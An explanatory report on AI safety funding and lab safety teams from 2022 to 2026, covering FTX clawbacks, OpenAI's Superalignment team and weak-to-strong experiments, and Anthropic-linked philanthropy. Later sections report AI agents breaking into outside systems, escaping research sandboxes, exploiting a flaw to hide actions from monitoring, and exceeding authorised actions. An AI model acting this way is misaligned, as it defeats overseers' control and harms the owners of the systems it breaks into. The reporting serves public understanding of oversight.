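In early November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, and the exchange could not pay them all. It had secretly let Bankman-Fried's trading firm use their deposits. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

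After FTX collapsed, grantees who had been promised money but not yet paid lost it. A researcher who had left a job in October because of a promised grant might have had no income in December.

Those who had already received money might have to return it, even if they had done nothing wrong, because US bankruptcy law aims to recover assets for the people a failed company owes. The estate (the company's remaining assets and legal claims) can seek to undo some payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, here since 13 August. It can also seek to recover gifts made in the two years before the filing if the company was already insolvent and received nothing of similar value in return.

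*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports that many donations made after 11 August 2022 had to be returned, and therefore excludes grants after 1 August from its total. But the Future Fund was only nine months old when FTX collapsed, so all its grants fell within the two-year limit for clawbacks. In practice, small grantees were less exposed, since suing someone over $50,000 could cost the bankruptcy estate more than it recovered.

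Some organisations returned their FTX money. ARC said it would give up its $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to the exchange's customers or creditors. Open Philanthropy granted ARC the same amount that November, which suggests it meant to replace the FTX money. In December 2023 Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Long-Term Future Fund and 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX in 2022.

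### The Center for AI Safety's lost donor

The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022. If it had to repay all of this, the $5.16 million Open Philanthropy gave it in November would cover 79% of the repayment and leave nothing for research.

The centre did not have to repay the money immediately. In October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court for permission to demand records of the payments, saying the centre had declined to provide them voluntarily. So almost a year after the collapse, and five months after the extinction statement made the centre famous, it still did not know how much of its 2022 income it could keep. A cautious nonprofit in this position would hold the disputed money in reserve and plan its hiring around its other donors.

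Most of that other money came from Open Philanthropy. After the November grant, it gave the centre $4,025,729 in general support in April 2023, and $1,433,000 for a philosophy fellowship and research prizes. In October 2023 it gave a further $1,866,559 as what it called an exit grant, a final payment to help a group adjust when a funder ends its regular support. With the November grant, these came to about $12.5 million, nearly twice what FTX had given.

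The Center for AI Safety therefore lost one large donor and, within a year, faced the end of regular support from another. Its fame probably made it easier to find new donors, an advantage most FTX grantees lacked.

### How Open Philanthropy responded

Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to reduce long-term risks, including AI, while it worked out how much money was left for this work. It also invited people who had lost FTX grants to apply for help. Both decisions made sense because FTX's collapse left many more good projects in need of a donor. Open Philanthropy had to be more selective about ordinary applications, but it could also do a lot of good by rescuing the best of FTX's projects.

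According to its database, Open Philanthropy made about $0.7 million in AI grants in September and October 2022 and about $12.3 million in November and December, including the grants to the Center for AI Safety, ARC and MATS. Some of these grants were probably under way before FTX failed, so the increase may not all have been a response to the collapse. Open Philanthropy also gave Effective Ventures $11.4 million in general support in December.

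Open Philanthropy was poorly placed to replace all of FTX's funding. Its available assets had fallen by about half, according to Longterm Wiki, though they later recovered. It also had few people who could judge technical research. Ajeya Cotra, who began making grants for such research in November 2022, later said she was the only person there who worked mainly on funding technical projects.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave more than $750 million to all causes, nearly double its earlier level, but its AI safety funding fell by about 36%, from $72 million to $46 million. Part of the drop came from large 2022 grants that were not repeated, such as $13.3 million to MIT for research on AI trends.

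The Survival and Flourishing Fund did more to offset the loss. Its grants across all causes rose from $18.1 million in 2022 to $42.3 million in 2023. The increase of $24.2 million was about three-quarters of the estimated $32 million that FTX had given to AI safety. The new money may have gone to different people, because many of FTX's regrantors had supported individuals, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly gave to organisations.

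### How many people worked in the field

80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, about 300 of them on technical research. It was 90% confident that the total was between 200 and 1,000. The range is wide because nobody kept a register, and because it was unclear whether to count people such as researchers who make image classifiers more reliable.

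*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated the size of the safety teams at four companies:

| Company | Safety researchers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10–40 |
| OpenAI | 5–20 |
| Google DeepMind | 5–20 |
| Conjecture | 5–15 |

These total 25 to 95 people, or 8% to 32% of the 300 technical researchers. The company figures are educated guesses, but if both estimates are roughly right, most technical safety researchers in this period still worked outside these companies, at universities, in nonprofits or on their own.

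The same source estimated that the companies spent about $32 million a year on safety research (range $19–54 million), assuming that an employee costs about twice their salary once benefits, offices and computing are included. Adding the main philanthropic grants in 2023 (about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund) gives $112 million, or about $280,000 for each of 400 people. Under the same assumption, the average salary would be about $140,000, which is believable for the field. The estimates of money and people are therefore at least compatible, although some grants paid for students and courses rather than researchers.

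More than 200 people listed "AI safety" as an interest on their Google Scholar profiles. This count includes people at companies and nonprofits as well as academics, but it excludes anyone without a profile.

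## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the lab teams that came after, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years, and the company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. Leike said that most of the existing alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

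RLHF would not be enough, because people could not reliably judge the work of such systems. Leike and Sutskever therefore planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human expert, then run it on a vast amount of computing power to work out how to align more capable systems.

This would make the problem easier, since people have a better chance of checking a system at roughly their own level. But alignment research is hard to check even when people do it. If the automated researcher produced a misleading experiment and nobody noticed, the mistake could affect every system it later helped align. The team hoped to guard against this partly by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether its tests could detect them.

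### How much 20% was worth

OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. That amount was fixed, so it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and tripled its total every year, a rate chosen only for illustration. The table shows the team's share if it received 20 units every year, and if it received 20 units in total, spread evenly over four years.

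| Year | OpenAI's total | Share with 20 units a year | Share with 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The team would get 2% of OpenAI's computing over the four years under the generous reading and 0.5% under the other. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to a person familiar with the team's work, OpenAI never told the team which reading was right. The company might also have meant to provide 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

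OpenAI could have kept its promise even if the team's share of its compute shrank. Twenty units of compute would run as many experiments of the same size in the fourth year as in the first, but the team needed to study OpenAI's most capable models, and experiments on those tend to need more compute as the models grow.

### A small model teaches a large one

The team could not test its methods on an AI smarter than people, because none existed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) instead used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman AI.

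The researchers first trained the small model on correct answers to a task, so that it became a mediocre supervisor. The small model then labelled new examples, with many mistakes, and the researchers trained the large model, the student, on these labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to measure its performance with perfect supervision, which served as the ceiling.

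They measured how much of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling the student closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, then the student has recovered half the gap (15 of 30 percentage points). A student that only copied its supervisor would score 60% and recover none of it.

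The student may avoid copying its supervisor's mistakes, even though training rewards copying, because a large model has already learned a great deal from internet text. Labels that are mostly right may be enough to indicate the intended task, and the student can then use what it has learned where the supervisor is wrong.

Burns and colleagues tried this with models from the GPT-4 family. The largest used about 10 million times as much computing in training as the smallest. The student did better than its supervisor in almost every case. On 22 language tasks, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap.

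On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was only slightly weaker, but almost nothing when the supervisor was one of the smallest models. Results were worst in training a reward model for ChatGPT, where students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Of the three settings, this one mattered most for OpenAI's purposes because the company used reward models to train ChatGPT. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further advances.

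### Helping the student disagree

Two simple changes improved some of the results. The first added a term to the training error that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. For example, if the supervisor labels a sarcastic film review as praise but the student rates it as very likely a complaint, the added term favors the student's answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the two models were close in size, the added term made little difference or worsened the results.

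The second change was to train in steps, using a small model to supervise a slightly larger one, which then supervised a larger one still, up to the largest. This helped with chess, where big gaps between models had been the problem, but only slightly with language tasks and not at all with reward models. The result matters for the Superalignment plan because that plan also relied on each system helping to align a more capable one.

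Students picked up some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, a student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned to copy its supervisor's errors. This is a version of the problem in the Alignment Research Center's diamond story, where an AI learns to report what its supervisors would believe. Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

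Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the experiment may have been easier than the real problem. A future AI will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and could be very good at predicting human errors, whereas GPT-4 had little training in imitating a small language model. GPT-4's training data also included text by people who could do these tasks well, and no such text exists for abilities beyond any human's. Nobody could calculate the performance gap recovered for a superhuman AI, because that requires a set of correct answers.

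A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), supported the main finding by proving that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least a measure of how much the two disagree. It also found that the supervisor's quality limits the student's performance, and that too much training on weak labels harms it. Neither work tested a student that was trying to deceive its supervisor, the behavior Leike and Sutskever most feared from a superintelligent system.

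### Ten million dollars for outsiders

The team also funded research outside OpenAI through *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million program in partnership with Eric Schmidt, an early investor in Anthropic. University groups, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get $150,000 for one year, half for living expenses and half for computing and other research costs.

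The Fast Grants budget was larger than the roughly $7 million awarded in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round, but it would cover only five grants of the maximum size. A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* pointed out that at least half the money came from Schmidt's side, so the programme was less of a sacrifice for OpenAI than it appeared. Weak-to-strong generalisation was among the topics the team most wanted to fund, so the grants spread OpenAI's research agenda to universities.

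### How the team ended

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he voted to fire Sam Altman and then regretted it. Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months into its planned four-year project and told the roughly 25 remaining members that they would move to other jobs in the company.

Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. It got a much smaller allowance from OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, managers routinely refused. The team produced the weak-to-strong experiments but, according to one of the six, could not carry out its more ambitious ideas.

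Five of them said the shortage got worse after the fight over Altman, because Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, stopped working at the company and nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for chips. One said the shortage had existed from the start, which would mean OpenAI was already failing to keep its promise while Sutskever was in good standing.

The sources were anonymous, and some may have been angry with their employer, but they had a good reason to hide their names. OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back shares, which could be worth a great deal, from former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this provision, OpenAI had never used it and the company would change it. Leike's public complaint also matched the anonymous sources' account.

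OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had replied to Leike on X, where they thanked him and said that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones, and did not give a figure for the team's computing power.

OpenAI's strongest defence is that the promise had more than three years left to run, and that OpenAI had said in its 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute to the problem. It could therefore have given the computing to other groups later. To make this defence convincing, OpenAI would have needed to publish some account of how it did so, and it appears not to have published one.

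Leike went to Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over the alignment work after him, also left for Anthropic in August 2024. That October, OpenAI also broke up a group that advised it on how ready the company and the world were for much more capable AI.

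### OpenAI moves safety into research

Two groups did most of the remaining safety work on OpenAI's products. Safety Systems, which Johannes Heidecke began leading in 2024, trained models to behave well and built safeguards around them. The Preparedness team tested whether new models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid.

Heidecke left in July 2026 in a reorganisation that put safety and research under one executive, Mia Glaese, who had worked on DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis and reported to Glaese. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI had now placed its safety organisation under a research leader twice in under two years.

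Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the company was training and releasing models faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) also quotes him as saying that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

Chen had a point, because a team that sees a model only when it is nearly finished can't change much about it. The drawback is that Glaese became responsible for both research progress and the people who might need to slow it down. A separate team is vulnerable if it loses the executive who can argue for it, as Superalignment did. Either arrangement depends on whether company leaders will accept a delay when their safety staff ask for one.

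A few weeks later the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied the report, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. A spokesperson told Constantin that the company still had the team, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

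The two sides agree that senior staff in different teams now handle different risks. They mainly disagree about whether that still counts as a team. Constantin argued that no single group could still see all the risks together. Jain might be able to, but she also had to run the rest of OpenAI's safety systems. OpenAI had hired a new head of Preparedness earlier that year, and he was still in the job at the time of the July changes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

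### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind, by contrast, brought its safety groups together in one organisation in early 2024. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who had co-written the 2016 paper on the off-switch game, led it. The organisation included Rohin Shah's team, which studied the risks of more capable future systems, and another team that worked on Gemini, the model Google sells.

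Shah and his colleagues wrote in August 2024 that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, making it about 1.9 times as large as at the start of 2023. It grew more steadily than OpenAI's group of alignment researchers did over the same period, though the percentages don't give a head count. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, chairs a council that advises the company on the risks of its most capable systems. Google does not seem to have described any release that the council stopped.

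Anthropic grew much faster, from about 40 employees in April 2022 to roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). Its safety groups include Leike's team, Chris Olah's interpretability researchers and a safeguards team that works to prevent misuse. In 2025 it planned an executive risk council and an in-house security team, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. Anthropic does not say how many of its staff work on safety.

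Anthropic's safety policy gives one executive, the responsible scaling officer, a formal role in decisions about releasing models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who also oversees the development of new models, has held the post since late 2024. Like Glaese at OpenAI, he therefore has to balance safety against progress. He has more authority than any head of a safety team would, but delaying a release for safety reasons would also delay his own work.

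In April 2026, in its clearest case of holding back a product, Anthropic decided not to release its most advanced model, Claude Mythos, to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. More than 50 organisations got access to strengthen their defences. Observer reported that Anthropic gave responsibility for this limited release to Anthropic Labs, a new unit for experimental products. One of the unit's two leaders, Ben Mann, had worked on alignment, but the arrangement still made people whose main job was building products partly responsible for an important safety decision.

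Anthropic has also lost senior safety staff. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, left in February 2026, writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to "truly let our values govern our actions". The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* compared him with the researchers who had left OpenAI. Sharma's statement was much less specific than Leike's, which complained about a shortage that other people could confirm. Sharma wrote about pressures on himself, the company and society.

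### OpenAI stops training, twice

In 2026 companies had to choose between safety and speed, and those choices showed more about how much safety work mattered to them than their organisation charts did. Soon after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave the break-in and this evidence as the company's two reasons for strengthening its safeguards and adjusting the pace of development.

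OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later. Its rules allow it to sell a Critical model if the safeguards are strong enough, so the finding changed how OpenAI released Astra but did not prevent the release.

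The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

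During the second pause, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is better evidence of safety staff's influence than either pause, because OpenAI appears to have held back a product over a test result, whereas both pauses followed something going wrong.

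Outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a trial review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

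### Three firings and four evaluators

On the day training resumed, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had been urging the company to keep its models' reasoning readable. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which lets people check for signs of bad intentions. The three feared that new designs would hide more of this reasoning.

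OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. It said it fired them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The three denied sharing anything confidential and said OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denied leaking to the press. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the *Hindustan Times* republication of a *Wall Street Journal* report, states that OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, which also involved Greenblatt. Korbak therefore had an official reason to talk to him, though OpenAI had not approved their use of the messaging app Signal.

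Outsiders can't judge the accusation without seeing the evidence. The firings may have discouraged others anyway, since Korbak said former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* describes a similar case from April 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

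In September Altman promised to match Anthropic's plan to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the same week California sued the company over what the state called a loss of control of its AI. Apollo would put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study, among other things, whether its models could secretly work against their developers.

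The evaluators would get model versions, source code and training data only as each project required. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the deal fell short of Altman's promise. It does seem to fall short, since an employee can follow up something unexpected without first showing that it belongs to an agreed project. Anthropic's deal with METR also has limits. Anthropic told employees not to share some kinds of information with METR's staff, including details of how it designs its models.

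### Anthropic moves its engineers

Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that 150 product engineers would temporarily move to security, reliability and privacy work, with security as the priority. It also ended a pause on outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The 150 engineers equalled about 6.5% of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, but probably a smaller share by August, when its workforce was larger.

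Moving that many people off products is expensive, so it is good evidence that the company took the problem seriously, but it did not turn the engineers into alignment researchers. Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on poor security and partly on the models' tendency to do harm in order to finish a narrow task. Stronger barriers can contain such a model but don't reduce that tendency.

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next generation of models in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others would follow, including some senior technical leaders.

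Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which distinguishes it from OpenAI's pauses. He considered six weeks substantial because the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over a competitor, the delay would use up nearly half of it.

Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, so the delay was also a test of how investors would react to a company putting safety ahead of its schedule. Its shares rose 8% after the announcement, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, though the one-day rise could have had other causes. Amodei said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

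## New money and conflicts of interest, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $80 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Open Philanthropy's main donors, had been among its earliest investors, and its founders had promised to give away most of their wealth. Safety research groups outside the labs could therefore expect more money if Anthropic did well, and some of those groups were responsible for checking Anthropic's work.

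### Open Philanthropy looks for other donors

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for about $40 million worth of technical safety research, trying to catch up. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the foundation had been slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety work more valuable. Its technical grants more than tripled in 2025.

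The foundation presented this delay as a reason for other donors to join. The separate AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some technical work before Open Philanthropy increased its spending.

Other donors could also support groups that Good Ventures could not. Good Ventures turned down some grants that the foundation's staff thought outstanding, and it was a poor fit for some conservative policy groups. Many of the best grantees wanted only a minority of their money to come from any one donor. If a group accepts at most half its budget from Good Ventures and has raised $1 million elsewhere, Good Ventures can give it only $1 million. Another $100,000 from a new donor would let Good Ventures give $100,000 more.

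The foundation claimed that the AI safety grants it recommended to other donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next-best grants. It gave no calculation for this range, and it was trying to attract those donors.

Donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $100 million through the foundation in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, that these donors gave over $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of the foundation's total. Much of this probably went to causes other than AI safety. The foundation said it had raised more than $300 million from outside donors for global health in the last few years, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder).

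### Larger grants in 2026

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to give about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI projects that year. The *AI safety funder bulletin* had counted about $400 million in AI safety grants for 2025.

Other causes got more money too. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 budget for charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion, and gave $212 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It called the increase a "one-off surge" and said it was spending more mainly because it expected Good Ventures and others to give more in the future.

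Observer reported that the foundation's largest technical AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a new nonprofit. Resolution wants to develop alignment methods that people can trust more, or to find out why this is hard. It plans to use AI for some of its theoretical work and to run small and medium-sized experiments, but not to train large models itself.

The grant is worth up to $160 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base is $108 million, including a small budget for grants to others, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The base is more than two-thirds of what the foundation gave to all technical safety research in 2025.

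Coefficient Giving confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after their first conversation, which is fast for a new organisation with no other funder. However, the foundation can withhold about a third of the money if hiring goes badly. The published conditions concern Resolution's size rather than its results, so the researchers have a lot of freedom, but Coefficient Giving will have to judge for itself whether the work is good.

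METR, which tests frontier models, got its first large grant in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. The project raised about $38 million for METR and the think tank RAND to develop tests for dangerous abilities. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubled this to $142 million a year, but donors often commit money for several years, so METR's annual income may be much lower.

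Redwood Research's reported $36 million in November 2025 was also a big increase over the $25.4 million Open Philanthropy had given it in 2021, 2022 and 2023 combined.

### Government money

In 2023, Britain set up the group that became its AI Security Institute, with an initial £100 million. In 2025, the institute started the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers, with Anthropic among its backers. The institute also funds METR, which earns a small part of its income by providing technical help to the European Union's AI Office.

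Governments also use work that philanthropists paid for. Open Philanthropy funded Cybench, a test of hacking ability, and LAB-Bench, a test of biological knowledge. National AI safety institutes adopted both tests. Redwood developed safeguards against uncooperative models with the foundation's support, and researchers at the British institute now work on the same kind of safeguards.

In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argued that donors should usually pay for long experiments and then ask elected governments to expand the successful ones. Governments have far more money than the richest donors, and their budgets don't depend on the share price of one company, but a new government can cut a safety institute's budget.

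### Moskovitz's Anthropic shares

*One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on Moskovitz from the day of Anthropic's listing. Moskovitz had invested early in the company and served as a nonvoting board observer. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling them. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit.

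Moskovitz told the newspaper that they had invested to promote safety. He thought AI was advancing too quickly and wanted Anthropic and its competitors to "slow down and stop racing". Few early investors say this about a company on the day it goes public, so it is some evidence that he cares about more than the share price. He did not say what the nonprofit would do with the shares.

Holden Karnofsky, who once ran Open Philanthropy and helped build it into the largest source of outside money for AI safety, now helps write the rules at Anthropic, a company that outsiders are trying to check. He joined in early 2025, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president. According to Transformer, he led work on the new version of Anthropic's safety policy, which the company published in February 2026.

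### What the founders promised

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated that each owned about 1.8% of the company. When investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, Transformer put the combined pledges at about $38 billion. In May investors valued it at $965 billion. At that valuation, the pledges would be worth about $97 billion (7 × 1.8% × $965 billion × 80%), though new investment may have reduced the founders' percentages.

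Anthropic also matches its employees' donations. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), Nan Ransohoff calls this the most aggressive donor matching scheme in the history of the technology industry. She estimates that Anthropic's future donations and the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, worth about $220 billion at the time, could together amount to about $370 billion in philanthropic assets.

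Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, rounded this to about $400 billion. If donors spent 10% of it each year, they would give away about $40 billion a year, roughly as much as five Gates Foundations. Berger warned that both the assets and the spending rate were highly uncertain. The table shows how much annual giving depends on each.

| Spent each year | If the assets are $200 billion | If the assets are $400 billion |
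|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| 5% | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $40 billion |

US private foundations must generally pay out 5% of their assets a year. Reich said giving rates even among the wealthy have stayed at about 1% to 1.5% a year. He worried that Anthropic's employees would put their money in donor-advised funds, which have no minimum payout, and leave it there. Berger replied that these funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich accepted roughly that figure, but pointed out that the average can include funds whose owners give away almost nothing.

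Reich also saw a reason for donors to give faster, since people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have little reason to save their money for later. This makes the 10% figure more plausible for AI researchers than for most rich people, though it depends on donors acting on their predictions.

The $40 billion would cover every cause from vaccines to housing, so AI safety would get only part of it. Berger expects new donors to give well under half the money on the advice of groups like his. Roughly half the assets belong to the OpenAI Foundation, which makes its own decisions.

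The money could also disappear if the companies lose value. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that outside scrutiny of the labs is coming to depend on their valuations. A crash would not wipe out the field, because Moskovitz's Facebook fortune already provides a large sum that does not depend on Anthropic. But groups that had hired in expectation of the new money would be in trouble, much as FTX's grantees were in 2022. One difference is that a bankruptcy court would be unlikely to take back donations that employees made from honestly earned shares.

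### Too few grantmakers

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving said that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years, but that very few advisers could vet the opportunities. It expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

If a tenth of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, donors would have $4 billion a year to spend. Spending it would take between 40 and 133 grantmakers, at $30–100 million each. Coefficient Giving was struggling to fill its vacancies and extended its application deadline because too few people had applied.

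One commenter, who had sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that the shortage was that serious. The fund hires temporary grantmakers who spend a month or two investigating and then direct millions of dollars. The commenter named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that they thought could each use another $10 million.

A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that some groups with funding gaps were trying to find other donors, some would not use more money well enough to meet the foundation's standard, and others were waiting for staff to review them. The foundation was also spending more time finding people to start new organisations, which takes far more work than answering applications. It had closed a call for proposals to free staff for this. *Project Tailwind*, its call for founders of new AI safety initiatives, had appeared by September 2026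 and follows the same approach.

These answers explain why staff time can be scarce even when good groups need money. But they show that part of the shortage comes from Coefficient Giving's choices, since it could give more to groups it already knows if it lowered its standard. The shortage also makes very large grants attractive. Resolution's $160 million equals about 90 average-sized 2025 grants, and it probably took much less staff time than 90 separate investigations.

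### The allegation against METR

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that frontier labs should give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and named METR as an example. Two days later, newsletter writer Kevin Bass argued on X that METR could not be independent of Anthropic. Protos, which had not verified the allegation, reported that his post drew nearly five million views.

Bass (2026) claims that Moskovitz put more than $7 billion in Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, where they make up most of the portfolio. Good Ventures funds the groups that fund METR, so METR would lose its funding if Anthropic failed. Bass concludes that METR cannot risk damaging Anthropic and is effectively "on Anthropic's payroll".

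Moskovitz and Tuna put their shares in a nonprofit. Moskovitz called it "our foundation", which suggests he meant Good Ventures, but their spokesman would not confirm a name, and Berger said the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing groups its private investments together, so it doesn't show whether the foundation holds the shares.

The stake may be worth less than the $7.7 billion Bass gives. Forbes estimated that the couple had donated up to 0.8% of Anthropic, and $7.7 billion is the value of the full 0.8% at the May valuation.

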